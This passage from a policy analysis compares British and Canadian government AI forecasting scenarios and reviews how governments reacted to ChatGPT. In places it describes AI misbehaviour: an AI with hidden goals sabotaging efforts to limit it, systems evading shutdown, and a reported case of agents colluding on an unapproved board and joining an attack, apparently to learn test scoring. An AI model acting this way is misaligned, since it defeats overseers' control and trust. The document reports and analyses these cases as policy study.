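|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Better at a minority of cognitive tasks | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
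| Open Frontier | Better at a minority of cognitive tasks | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | Equal to an average person at most cognitive tasks | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | Equal to an average person at most cognitive tasks | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | Better than experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028 because developers run short of computing power and specialised data and reach the limits of current designs. AI still writes nearly all code, but organisations give it little freedom, and job losses are mostly among junior staff. In Open Frontier, AI is equally capable, but models that anyone can download almost catch up with the best private ones. This gives businesses cheap AI, but it also gives criminals software that can run cyber campaigns for weeks. Although AI in this scenario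 is below human level, operators occasionally lose control of systems, which then gather resources and evade shutdown.

AI's capabilities are also almost identical in Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, so measuring them would not show which scenario to expect. In both, AI can do most of a remote worker's job, including projects that would take an experienced person a month. In Augmented Growth, the law, social attitudes and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks. Unemployment stays stable, and the economy could grow by as much as a third over the 2030s. In Transformation Economy, most firms automate many remote jobs from 2029, and only half of those who lose their jobs find new ones. British growth falls because people have less to spend and much of the profit goes abroad.

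In Take-Off, AI automates AI research and improves very quickly. The leading system, which picked up hidden goals during training, controls critical systems and secretly sabotages attempts to limit it. Its developers dismiss the warning signs because they are racing China. Unemployment rises above recession levels, yet the economy grows as fast as in the post-war boom.

Oddly, mass unemployment reduces growth in Transformation Economy but accompanies a boom in Take-Off. The UK Government explains that in Take-Off an investment boom and luxury spending by the rich make up for lost wages. The government says this assumption needs more economic modelling, so a treasury should not rely on the boom when estimating future tax revenue.

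### What moved from the edge to the centre

The scenarios changed most in their treatment of self-improving AI. In 2023 the office classed an AI that repeatedly improved itself to superintelligence as a wild card, and the scenario "Advanced AI on a Knife Edge" included only evidence that the new system might be able to improve itself. In 2026 rapid self-improvement drives one of the five main scenarios, although the office does not call the result superintelligence.

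The treatment of misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its operators did not intend, changed in the same way. In "Knife Edge", which scores 4 for safety, the evaluators cannot tell whether the AI is hiding something. In its successor, "Take-Off", which scores 1, the AI is deceiving them. The office also went from saying it could not rule out existential harm to stating in its main findings that AI could cause it if government does not intervene.

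The lowest capability score also came to describe more capable AI. In "AI Disappoints", the AI of 2030 struggles with multi-step tasks and usually needs close supervision. In Slow Burn, which has the same capability score of 1, AI outperforms experts in software engineering and cybersecurity. The office lowered the capability score from 3 to 1 when it turned "Wild West" into Open Frontier, although the newer scenario contains much more capable AI. A reader who compared only the scores would wrongly conclude that the office had become more sceptical.

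### The scenarios against AI in December 2026

The "AI Disappoints" scenario was out of date by 2026, four years before its target year. According to UK Government figures from the evaluation organisation METR, the best models could complete software tasks of about 4 minutes in March 2024 and 12 hours in February 2026, with a success rate of around 50 per cent. The February figure already exceeds the roughly nine hours that the OECD's "Progress Continues" scenario implies for December 2026.

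In two of the 2023 scenarios, shortages also push developers in a new direction. In one, a lack of chips leads open-source developers to combine small systems into powerful agents, and in the other, a lack of data centres makes companies concentrate on specialised AI. In fact, the largest technology companies more than doubled their capital spending between 2023 and 2025 and kept building general models.

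GO-Science made one very good forecast in "Wild West". Its "turning points" for 2025 included authoritarian states beginning to market AI worldwide at competitive prices. China's DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. By November 2026, American companies were adopting Chinese models because the models were cheap and worked well, according to a congressional report covered in The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026).

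Some features of the 2026 set arrived within six months:

| Feature | Scenario | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI writes nearly all code | Slow Burn and Open Frontier | True at Anthropic, where Claude wrote over 90 per cent of code contributions in September |
| AI far outperforms experts in mathematics | Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy | Partly true. AI has proved famous conjectures that had defeated mathematicians |
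| Agents coordinate against their operators' wishes | Open Frontier and Take-Off | Seen in tests at OpenAI |
| AI's reasoning is too opaque to check | Take-Off | Partly true, and getting worse |

The best evidence against a slowdown comes from mathematics. In the Slow Burn and Open Frontier scenarios, AI remains "limited at producing novel insights" in 2030. But in November 2026, an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026).

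The evidence on control is more mixed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated on an unapproved message board in July, and that about 700 had joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how a test was scored, which is very different from the lasting hidden goals in Take-Off. But the agents came from a leading private laboratory, whereas GO-Science had placed its runaway agents in a world dominated by open models. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that the best models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, which would make it harder for officials to notice hidden goals if they did develop.

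Mass unemployment has not arrived. In *No Widespread Displacement...*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. The labour market in December 2026 therefore resembles Slow Burn, the mildest scenario, in which the most junior workers are hit first, but AI has some of the capabilities described in the middle scenarios. The office expected such mixtures, but they make it harder for a department to tell which scenario it is in.

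The middle scenarios may also put AI's progress in software too late. The rise in task length from 4 minutes to 12 hours is a 180-fold increase in 23 months, or one doubling about every three months. Elsewhere the same document gives a doubling time of seven months. Reaching a working month, roughly 160 hours, would take another 3.7 doublings. AI would get there in spring 2028 at the slower rate and in early 2027 at the faster one, well before 2030. The UK Government rightly warns that this measure covers mainly software and provides little evidence about messier work. But a department that employs many programmers should plan for an earlier date than the scenarios give.

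### How departments should use them

GO-Science recommends three exercises. In "backcasting", officials choose the future they want in 2030 and work backwards to the steps that would lead there. In a stress test, they try a policy in all five scenarios and look for actions that help in several. They can also test plans against shocks, such as a policy that fails or a trend that stops.

The Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) lists six further tasks for departments. One is to decide what to measure to tell which scenario is approaching. The 2023 scenarios included some of these signs in their turning points for 2025. The 2026 scenarios have no equivalent list for 2027 or 2028, so each department must produce its own.

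### The case for and against probabilities

Neither set includes estimates of how likely each scenario is. One objection is that a department can then prepare for whichever future requires the least change. This was harder in 2023, when the office deliberately left out favourable futures. In 2026 it added Augmented Growth to give a more balanced picture. Ministers who want to avoid difficult decisions could now plan for that scenario, in which wages rise, public services improve and unemployment is stable.

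The UK Government says that likelihoods are outside the scope of its scenario work, and that deep uncertainty, unlike risk, cannot be resolved by gathering more data or calculating probabilities. In 2023, the Government Office for Science also called quantitative forecasting "a limited tool" because it often over- or underestimates technological progress and can miss the effects of law, culture and public attitudes.

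Another argument for the office's position is that any detailed scenario is improbable, so a minister might wrongly dismiss Take-Off if it were given a low probability. Each scenario combines outcomes on six uncertainties. If each outcome had a 50 per cent chance and all were independent, the combination would have a 1 in 64 chance, or less than 2 per cent. The uncertainties are not independent, so the real figure would differ.

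This is a good reason not to put a probability on a whole scenario, but it does not apply to single questions. The office could have estimated the chance that AI will do month-long office tasks by 2028, or that British unemployment will pass 8 per cent by 2030. It already makes rougher judgments, such as that AI will "likely" operate more autonomously by 2030. Probabilities for a dozen such questions would make it harder for readers to choose a scenario because it is comforting, and anyone could check them later.

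The Department of Health and Social Care is the only department whose choice of scenarios is public. It assumed that AI would be highly capable and used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. It extended each scenario further into the future and interviewed clinicians, regulators and people from the AI sector about them. The assumption was sensible, and it amounts to treating a slowdown as unlikely. But it also excluded Open Frontier, in which cheap, modifiable AI helps attackers disrupt critical infrastructure. Such attacks are a serious danger to hospitals whether or not AI progress slows.

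### AI as a chronic risk

The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, which the Cabinet Office and GO-Science published in 2025, classifies AI as one of 26 chronic risks, meaning long-term problems that erode the economy, communities, the way of life or national security. The National Risk Register separately covers acute risks, which are events serious enough to need an emergency response. "Impacts from use and capability of artificial intelligence" comes under technology and cyber security, while disinformation and the dominance of large technology companies have their own entries. According to the analysis, probability-based assessments work less well for chronic risks because these are systemic and lasting.

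Classifying AI as a chronic risk suits gradual harms such as dependence on AI or the loss of entry-level jobs. It suits the Take-Off scenario much less well, because there AI overtakes experts from 2029 and the workforce changes suddenly. The UK government says that chronic risks can make acute ones more likely and more serious, for example when climate change worsens severe weather. Its advice for workshops includes an example in which several chronic risks combine, with AI-designed ransomware striking firms that cannot find enough security staff. Still, an emergency planner who finds AI listed under chronic risks might expect to have decades to prepare, although GO-Science's scenarios suggest it could be a few years.

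### The five questions

| Question | 2023 set | 2026 set |
|---|---|---|
| Did the authors name language models or generative AI? | Yes, with GPT-4 as a leading example | Yes, including agents built on them |
| Did they expect one system to do many tasks? | Yes in most scenarios, though one relies on specialised systems | Yes, in all five |
| Did they give a date or a rate? | 2030, with turning points in 2025 | 2030, with some changes from 2028 or 2029 and a doubling time for task length |
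| Did they foresee the consequences? | Cheap Chinese AI, misuse and the difficulty of testing, but too much disruption from open-source developers | Effects on jobs, tax, public services and war, most of which cannot be checked yet |
| How did they treat AGI? | One scenario has an apparent AGI, and superintelligence is a wild card | AI beyond expert level in one scenario, with advice not to fixate on the term |

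Both sets of scenarios answer the second question better than any British defence report. The definition of frontier AI made the range of tasks a model can do the starting point, so officials had to consider what happens when the same model writes code, advises patients and helps a fraudster.

The answer to the third question is weaker because every scenario ends in 2030. This makes the scenarios easy to compare, but differences in timing appear only as differences in how far AI gets by that year. A department that wants to plan for Take-Off in 2028 or Augmented Growth in 2035 would have to rewrite the scenario.

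## Canada's ranking of possible disruptions

Britain's Government Office for Science declined to say which of its AI scenarios was most likely, but Policy Horizons Canada, the Canadian government's foresight centre, asked officials and foresight specialists to rate the likelihood of an AI shock and 34 other possible disruptions. *Disruptions on the Horizon* (2024) presents the results. The survey took place more than a year after ChatGPT's release, so generative AI was already familiar when respondents ranked AI against war, disease and climate change.

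### How the agency built the ranking

Policy Horizons collected possible disruptions from published research, expert interviews, conversations with policymakers and workshops with foresight practitioners. It chose 35 and described each in the present tense, as if it had already happened. The list includes a world war, a civil war in the United States, unaffordable housing and an economic boom in the Arctic.

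About 500 people from inside and outside the federal government then answered a survey. They rated each disruption's likelihood and impact from 1 (low) to 5 (high) and estimated how soon it could occur, from one year to "10+". For each of seven disruptions chosen in advance, they also named two others that would become more likely if it happened.

Policy Horizons Canada shows the average scores only as positions on a chart, so the ranks are easier to compare. These are the ten disruptions with the highest combined likelihood and impact:

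| Overall rank | Disruption | Likelihood rank | Impact rank | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | People cannot tell what is true and what is not | 1 | 8 | 3 |
| 2 | Biodiversity is lost and ecosystems collapse | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| 3 | Emergency response is overwhelmed | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| 4 | Cyberattacks disable critical infrastructure | 9 | 7 | 4 |
| 5 | Billionaires run the world | 5 | Below 10 | 5 |
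| 6 | Artificial intelligence runs wild | 10 | Below 10 | 6 |
| 7 | Vital natural resources are scarce | Below 10 | 10 | 8 |
| 8 | Downward social mobility is the norm | 6 | Below 10 | 5 |
| 9 | Healthcare systems collapse | Below 10 | 3 | 6 |
| 10 | Democratic systems break down | Below 10 | 9 | 6 |

"Artificial intelligence runs wild" ranked sixth overall, although it was only tenth for likelihood and outside the top ten for impact. Many other disruptions ranked high on one scale and low on the other. World war, for example, ranked first for impact but was not among the ten most likely.

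Counting from 2024, respondents expected that by about 2027 people would be unable to tell what is true, and that by about 2030 AI would run wild. These dates are averages, which can hide disagreement. If half the respondents had expected AI to run wild in two years and the other half in ten, the average would still be six, although nobody had chosen it. Averaging also helps explain why none of the 35 disruptions was expected within two years or more than nine years away. The scale had no option for "never", unlike the scales in Japan's Delphi surveys.

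### What "AI runs wild" means

The description is much milder than the title, which suggests machines that people cannot control. In it, AI develops rapidly and spreads everywhere, "society cannot keep up", and few people understand where and how others are using it. Policy Horizons Canada adds that competition could encourage developers to cut corners, and that the effects could include breaches of privacy and copyright, biased decisions, manipulative content, attacks on infrastructure, and heavy use of energy and water. The description doesn't mention AGI or a system that resists its operators.

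The wording probably affected the scores. An official who pictured confusing software and slow regulators had little reason to rate the impact as high as a world war's. An official asked about losing control of a superintelligence might have rated the impact higher and the likelihood lower. The sixth-place ranking is therefore very weak evidence of how seriously Canadian officials took AGI. The EU's trends report of the same year did mention AI "taking over" as an extreme risk, but did not rate it.

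None of the 35 disruptions in the survey is about AI replacing workers, so the 500 respondents could not rank that possibility. The closest is downward social mobility, which the agency attributes to unaffordable housing and insecure work. The omission is surprising because the agency had warned a year earlier that generative AI could cause layoffs in well-paid technical jobs.

The agency tried to correct for its respondents' blind spots. It chose eight "underanticipated" disruptions that it thought deserved more attention than their scores suggested, and explained that people sometimes call a high-impact event improbable because it is hard to imagine. AGI fits that description well, but the agency picked all eight from the same list of 35, which had no entry for AGI. The eight include failing antibiotics and uninsurable property, but none is about AI.

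### Could anyone prepare for it, or score it later?

"AI runs wild" is too vague to score. AI had developed rapidly and spread widely by December 2026, but there is no agreed way to measure whether society "cannot keep up." People could disagree even in 2035 about whether the disruption had already happened when the survey went out or still hadn't happened.

It isn't much better as a guide to preparation. An electricity planner, a privacy regulator and a water company could each find a reason for concern in the description, but they would need to do quite different things. Narrower disruptions would have helped all of them, for example:

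- An attack carried out by AI cuts off power or water to 100,000 Canadians for a day.
- A quarter of Canada's customer-service jobs disappear within two years.
- An AI system runs outside its developer's control for a month.

Respondents could have given a probability and a year for each of these, and the agency could later have checked those forecasts. Ratings on the 1-to-5 scale can't be checked this way, even for a precise event, because a 4, like the British defence ministry's "likely", has no fixed meaning.

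"People cannot tell what is true and what is not" is somewhat better, but it combines two problems. One is whether people can recognise machine-made text, pictures and video, which researchers can test by showing people real and artificial examples. The other is whether people can find out if a claim is true. Someone who cannot spot a fake video of a minister resigning can still check the news from a source they trust. Even if nobody could recognise machine-made media, a society might not reach the point in the description, where it is "almost impossible" to know what is fake or real.

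Even so, the first-place ranking was useful. The agency deserves little credit for spotting fake media, which were already a familiar worry in 2024. But a minister with a limited budget could see that respondents ranked this disruption above cyberattacks and expected it sooner.

### A "perfect storm"

Policy Horizons Canada identified six highly ranked disruptions that respondents saw as closely linked: AI running wild, the loss of agreed truth, cyberattacks, rule by billionaires, the breakdown of democracy and overwhelmed emergency services. It warned that they could reinforce one another in a "perfect storm". Unmet basic needs, clashes over values and the unravelling of Canadian unity ranked lower but were strongly linked to these six.

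This is the exercise's most useful idea for AI policy, because it shows that AI could do much of its damage through other systems. A department responsible for elections might ignore AI as a technology but would notice it as a cause of false information, and one responsible for hospitals might notice it as a cause of cyberattacks.

However, the agency went too far in concluding that the links make these disruptions more probable. Suppose that AI running wild and a breakdown of democracy each have a 50 per cent chance. If they are unrelated, the chance of both is 25 per cent. If each always accompanies the other, the chance of both rises to 50 per cent, but the chance of each is still 50 per cent. Links make several disruptions happening together more likely, but they don't make each one more likely than respondents first rated it, unless respondents forgot about the links when they gave those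 ratings. The agency also wrote that the links do not imply cause and effect, but then described feedback loops, which require cause and effect.

### What the agency expected before 2022

*Policy Horizons work*, Policy Horizons Canada's list of its projects, includes studies from 2012 on the digital economy and from 2013 on emerging technologies. None of the archived studies from 2011 to 2021 has AI in its title. "AI Futures" is now one of the agency's four areas of work.

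The best comparison with the 2024 ranking is *The Next Generation of Emerging Global Challenges* (2018), which the agency prepared for Canada's Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council. Analysts reviewed more than 600 weak signals, and 236 outsiders answered an online questionnaire about critical challenges. Software ranked the answers by how often people mentioned them and how many links they had to other answers.

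Public servants ranked conflict and mass migration first, futurists ranked unemployment caused by automation first, and academics ranked "AI develops capacity to exert will" first. The academics' choice is much closer to the fear of losing control of AI than anything in the 2024 survey. Only 27 academics took part, and Policy Horizons Canada warned readers not to treat the exercise as a proper opinion survey, but a good horizon scan should pick up unusual answers like this. None of the 16 challenges on the agency's final list was mainly about AI; they included surveillance, human enhancement and life in space.

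The chapter on the digital economy lists AI, blockchain and 3D printing among eight technologies that would transform work over two decades. Its main forecast is that online platforms will divide jobs into tasks and give each one to the cheapest competent bidder anywhere in the world. The bidders are mostly people, and AI's role is to match them with customers, whereas in the 2017 American forecast machines took over the parts of a job.

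The chapter does not mention AI that writes or programs. It comes close to describing AI that gives advice when it predicts that AI could relieve shortages of "knowledge and cognitive capacity" because people can copy AI quickly from one device to many. This is a good explanation of why a chatbot can serve millions of people at once. It also raises the question of which kinds of knowledge would become cheap first, but the chapter soon returns to freelance work and slow growth.

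The 2018 study also includes a challenge called "Truth Under Fire in a Post-Fact World", six years before a similar disruption ranked first. The challenge's summary attributes the problem to changes in the media and falling trust in institutions and experts, rather than to machine-made content. The summary of the challenge on the arts discusses new media and enhanced senses, but not pictures or stories made by AI. The agency identified a problem that generative AI would make worse, but did not anticipate generative AI.

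### From autocomplete to personal assistants

The agency responded quickly to ChatGPT with *The Future of Generative AI* (2023), which was first written in May of that year and looks at the five years after the chatbot's release. The report calls language models "well-developed autocomplete systems" and stresses their errors, but it also says that larger models with new algorithms "may continue to surprise". It therefore allows for further progress from scaling more plainly than the British defence ministry did a year later.

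It forecast that generative AI might partly or wholly automate copywriting, graphic design and many coding tasks, and help accountants, engineers and policy analysts do more, while the trades would see little change. The coding forecast has held up well. Anthropic, for example, relies on Claude to write its code.

AGI appears in this brief only in an endnote, where Policy Horizons Canada cites the paper *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* to show that GPT-4 can handle more than one kind of media. The paper argued that GPT-4 showed early signs of AGI.

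Policy Horizons Canada's *Foresight on AI* (2025) sets out ten "insights" on subjects such as privacy, bias, children's data and relationships. It treats the danger of extinction only as a story that might make people mistrust AI and so slow its adoption. Its most interesting technical point is that small models were catching up with older large ones. Phi-3, with 3.8 billion parameters, performed about as well as the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.5, so rules that cover only large models might miss dangerous small ones. This warning was useful, but it concerns how cheaply people can run existing abilities, and none of the ten insights covers what the largest models might do next.

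Some of the evidence was old by the time of publication in February 2025. The agency described GPT-4 Turbo as the model currently considered most powerful, based on a leaderboard it had consulted a year earlier. The choice of experts may have mattered more. The named contributors include many scholars of law, privacy and society, as well as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who are known for challenging exaggerated claims about AI. None of them worked for a leading AI laboratory, and Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, whom the OECD interviewed for its scenarios, is not among them, although some contributors chose to remain anonymous.

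In *AI agents could act as a personal assistant with minimal guidance* (2025), the agency imagined a general-purpose agent that carries out multi-step tasks around the clock. Policy Horizons Canada (2025) also suggested that AI could become more reliable and transparent, and that its remaining errors might be harder to notice. The warning about errors was sensible, but the best models' reasoning has since become less transparent.

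### Four scenarios with no AGI

Policy Horizons Canada's *Foresight on AI* (2026) combines 20 insights into four scenarios, illustrated with comics and invented documents, several dated 2035. In "AI everywhere all at once", sensors and software watch people constantly. In "Wired for connection", people rely on AI companions and let them manage friendships. "Algorithms in the shadows" is about unreliable systems that nobody can hold to account. It includes an invented park sign warning hikers not to trust AI about bears. In "Automation's ripples and riptides", AI transforms work, but most jobs are "not entirely automated", and some firms have to rehire staff they dismissed.

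None of the four includes AGI or superintelligence. The OECD had called both plausible by 2030 in trajectories it published a week earlier. The Canadian report instead describes an AI that still gives dangerous advice about bears in 2035.

The four Canadian scenarios could also all occur in the same country at the same time. Constant surveillance, AI companions, faulty decisions and disrupted offices already coexist to some extent, so a Canadian department would probably conclude that it was in all four. The British scenarios differ in how capable AI becomes, so a department can ask which one is approaching.

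The agency's position is defensible because very capable AI can still be unreliable, and governments have done serious harm with much simpler systems. Policy Horizons Canada cites the Dutch government, which resigned in 2021 after an algorithm wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud. A benefits office can learn more from that case than from a story about superintelligence. The 2026 scenarios also note a limit on productivity that many forecasts miss. If a person must check everything an AI produces, the work goes only as fast as that person can check it.

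The agency says its reports complement other work on AI in the Canadian government. Its staff also helped run the exercise behind CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*, which does consider a rogue superintelligence. But a department that deals with jobs or health is more likely to read the general scenarios than a security study, and those scenarios give it no reason to plan for AI that can do most of its work.

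### The five questions

The 2018 column covers the study's summary, its questionnaire and its chapter on the digital economy.

| Question | 2018 study | 2024 ranking | AI reports, 2023–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the authors name language models or generative AI? | No | Generative AI, but not language models | Yes, both |
| Did they expect one system to do many tasks? | No, though AI could spread scarce knowledge | Not discussed | Yes, including general-purpose assistants |
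| Did they give a date or a rate? | Two decades for the digital economy | Three years for the loss of truth, six for AI running wild | Five years in the 2023 brief, and examples set in 2035 |
| Did they foresee the consequences? | Insecure work, loneliness and distrust, mostly from other causes | False information and cyberattacks, but no disruption about AI and jobs | Automated coding, AI companions and tedious checking of AI's work |
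| How did they treat AGI? | Academics' top concern was AI with a will of its own, but it did not become a challenge | No entry | No scenario |

The ranking's dates are its main advantage over the agency's other work, and they would be more useful if the survey were repeated. The government's catalogue entry for *Disruptions on the horizon* (2024) describes an annual series but lists only the first issue. A second survey with the same wording would show whether respondents had moved AI up the list or brought its date forward. It could also include a separate, clearly defined entry for AGI, so that a low ranking would at least reflect what 500 people thought about AGI.

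## Whether ChatGPT was a wild card for governments

ChatGPT had made an AI shock easy to imagine by the time Policy Horizons Canada surveyed people about one. Before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, no major foresight report had described a free chatbot that tens of millions of people would try within weeks. Officials had far more warning of what the chatbot could do than of how fast people would take it up. Calling it a wild card would partly excuse the governments that missed it, but the label fits its rapid uptake better than its capabilities.

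### Public warnings from 2019 to 2022

OpenAI warned governments directly when it announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). It listed writing assistants and "more capable dialogue agents" among the likely uses, and misleading news articles, impersonation and automated spam among the likely abuses. It released larger versions of the model in steps over nine months, which left time between releases to study risks and benefits (Solaiman, 2019, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*). OpenAI also urged governments to monitor the spread and social effects of AI more systematically, and to measure progress in its capabilities. A government that followed this advice would have been tracking both developments, which later surprised officials.

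There were good reasons to discount the warning. OpenAI had an interest in making its work look powerful, and GPT-2 was erratic. Even on familiar subjects, it produced reasonable text only about half the time, and it sometimes described fires burning under water.

GPT-3 was harder to dismiss because people were paying to use it. By March 2021 more than 300 applications relied on it, and it was producing 4.5 billion words a day, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021). Developers had to join a waiting list until 18 November 2021, when OpenAI (2021) let anyone in a supported country sign up as a developer. By then the service included models trained to follow instructions and a "Playground" for trying them. An official could therefore have used something fairly close to ChatGPT a year before its release, but would have had to know the service existed and register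 for a tool meant for programmers.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), founded by Jason Matheny, got access earlier and tested GPT-3 on six tasks common in disinformation campaigns. In *Truth, Lies, and Automation* (2021), CSET reported that the model excelled at writing varied short messages on a theme, such as climate change denial, with little human help. In one experiment, the share of people who opposed sanctions on China doubled after they read five short messages that GPT-3 had written and the researchers had selected. CSET called its results a "low-end estimate" because a hostile state would have more resources and fewer scruples.

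Officials could learn about this without reading academic papers. Global Government Forum, a news site for civil servants, covered the study in May 2021 in *AI could scale up disinformation campaigns, researchers warn*. Breaking Defense published a similar warning that September in *Researchers Warn Of 'Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence-Generated Disinformation At Scale*. CSET's Andrew Lohn told the site that after half an hour of extra training, "all of a sudden, GPT was now a New York Times writer". CSET, OpenAI and the Stanford Internet Observatory discussed the same danger with outside experts in October 2021. But the results came out 15 months later, after ChatGPT's release, in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023).

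The broadest official warning came from the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which reported to Congress and the president in March 2021. According to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2021), the commissioners concluded that the government was not prepared to defend against AI-enabled threats or to adopt AI quickly for national security. NSCAI's *Final Report Executive Summary* states that not even electricity is a good comparison for AI. However, the commissioners were worried that the government was adopting AI too slowly, and did not warn that the public might adopt it too quickly for the government to keep up.

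The British government came closer to a practical response. In its *National AI Strategy*, published in September 2021, it promised to set up horizon scanning for AI safety within six to twelve months. It also said it took seriously the long-term risk of AGI with the wrong goals. Yet its everyday examples of AI were spam filters, film and music recommendations, navigation apps and payment checks. People looking for risks with those examples in mind could easily have overlooked a chatbot.

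### General-purpose AI in the 2022 draft of the AI Act

In autumn 2022, EU governments were writing rules for general-purpose AI. Agence Europe's *Czech Presidency of EU Council specifies European Commission’s means of action* reported in September that the Czech government, which was chairing the member states' negotiations in the Council of the EU, had proposed letting the European Commission decide later how the AI Act's duties would apply to these systems. According to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2022), the Czech government circulated the final compromise on 11 November. ChatGPT was released 19 days later.

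Ministers adopted it on 6 December, six days after ChatGPT's release. The digital policy group Open Future noted that the rules on general-purpose AI had not changed since late September, so ChatGPT had not influenced them.

The draft is good evidence that European officials had seen the problem with a law organised by purpose, but weaker evidence that they expected chatbots. The Council's definition mentioned question answering and translation, but the law firm blog Technology's Legal Edge (2022) used speech and image recognition as its examples when it explained the provisions to clients. The governments had also put off the hardest decision, which was what providers of these systems would have to do.

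### Where the figure of 100 million users comes from

The best-known evidence of ChatGPT's growth is an estimate by UBS, a Swiss bank, that the chatbot had 100 million monthly active users in January 2023. UBS used data from Similarweb, a company that estimates website traffic. Reuters' *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023) publicized the estimate worldwide.

According to Urgent Communications' *ChatGPT may be fastest-growing app of all time, UBS Says*, the figure behind the headline was 123 million unique visitors in January, up 116 per cent from December. That implies about 57 million in December, which is the number of "users" that the American think tank ITIF (2023) gives for the end of that month, so both figures seem to count website visitors. Synthedia's *OpenAI Rides ChatGPT Momentum to 667M Website Visits* (2023) gives total visits to OpenAI's website.

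| Month | Visits to OpenAI's website | Estimated unique visitors to ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | 18 million | ChatGPT came out on the last day |
| December 2022 | 304 million | 57 million |
| January 2023 | 667 million | 123 million |

Counting visitors is an imprecise way to count users. Someone with a phone and a laptop may be counted twice, and someone who found the service overloaded, as it often was that winter, may be counted without having used it. Similarweb discloses in *ChatGPT Tops 25 Million Daily Visits* (2023) that its data include estimates and extrapolations. According to AI Impacts' *How popular is ChatGPT?*, the earlier claim of one million users in five days seems to rest on a single tweet by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

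AI Impacts also found that the mobile game Pokémon GO had grown considerably faster than ChatGPT, so ChatGPT did not break the record for growth. The UBS analysts had said only that they could not recall a faster rise by a consumer internet app. But Pokémon GO's release followed months of publicity, whereas AI Impacts found no news article that mentioned ChatGPT before its launch.

Even if UBS's estimate was double the true figure, ChatGPT still attracted 50 million people in two months without advertising. *Has the ChatGPT bubble burst?* (Gordon, 2023) reports that traffic fell for the first time in June 2023, but the fall did not last. In April 2025 Altman said that about 10 per cent of the world, or roughly 800 million people, used OpenAI's systems "a lot" (Fortune, 2025).

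### How governments reacted

Officials began asking for instructions within about three months of ChatGPT's release. In February 2023 Australia's industry department sent its minister a briefing marked "Urgent" that called for a "rapid response" to ChatGPT, according to emails obtained for Capital Brief's *How ChatGPT set off alarm bells inside the Albanese government* (2023). That month, several British departments asked the new science and technology ministry whether staff could use chatbots for emails and routine policy work, and the ministry advised them to weigh the risks and benefits, according to Global Government Forum's *UK civil servants told to exercise caution around AI chatbot use* (2023). In Singapore, a member of parliament asked how the government would check reports and speeches that civil servants had written with ChatGPT. Puthucheary's *Implication if civil servants use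 ChatGPT* (2023) is the government's reply.

Schools could not wait for legislation either, because pupils already had the tool. England's education department issued guidance on generative AI in March 2023.

Italy went furthest. On 31 March its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, saying the company had no legal basis for collecting so much personal information to train its models and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after making changes. The authority could act within days because it used existing privacy law, while the AI Act was still more than a year from adoption.

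Britain's AI Council, a group of outside experts who advised the government, wrote to ministers in December 2022 to recommend building national capability in language models. *The UK Large Language Models opportunity* (AI Council, 2022) gave GPT-3 as its example of recent progress and did not mention ChatGPT. It warned that within two to five years such models might find and exploit weaknesses in software in real time, and by 2026 AI agents had done so. The government announced a taskforce on these models in March 2023, which grew into what is now the AI Security Institute.

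Meanwhile, EU legislators rewrote the part of the AI Act that they had left vague. The European Parliament added its own article on "foundation models", and by late 2023 the two sides were trying to merge their texts. The draft in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) defined a general-purpose model by its ability to do a wide range of tasks competently. It proposed stricter duties for the most powerful or widely used models, with two thresholds:

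- Training that used more than 10²⁶ calculations would count as a sign of exceptional capability. The final law lowered this to 10²⁵.
- Having at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU would count as a sign of significant reach.

Legislators had found a rough measure for both kinds of surprise, but neither measure was in the text they had adopted a year earlier. They also planned an AI Office within the European Commission. The Council of the EU expected it to be the first body in the world that could enforce rules on general-purpose models.

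### The argument that adoption was the surprise

The technology behind ChatGPT was not new in November 2022. OpenAI built the chatbot on a model from its GPT-3.5 series, a descendant of GPT-3, which developers had been using since 2020. It trained the model further for conversation and put it on a free web page.

The timing of governments' responses supports this argument. For more than two years, businesses used GPT-3 and researchers published warnings about it, but few governments did anything specific about language models. The urgent briefings began after ChatGPT increased the number of people using the technology directly from tens of thousands of developers to tens of millions of people. The comparison is imperfect because ChatGPT was also better than GPT-3, but the improvement was much smaller than the growth in users.

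Officials' statements also suggest that the success of tools like ChatGPT was what surprised people. In *ChatGPT in the Public Sector* (2023), a research team at the Council of the EU wrote that this "unprecedented success" had "caught many by surprise", and the OECD used similar words about generative AI. The Australian briefing cited growing public awareness and press coverage of jobs and cheating in exams. Neither the Council team nor the OECD said whether its own institution was among the "many" who were surprised.

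Langan Riekhof and Lin also use language models as an example of unexpectedly fast adoption. They contrast this with the light bulb, which took almost 70 years after Edison's version to reach most American homes. Even OpenAI seems to have underestimated demand, judging by how often its servers were overloaded.

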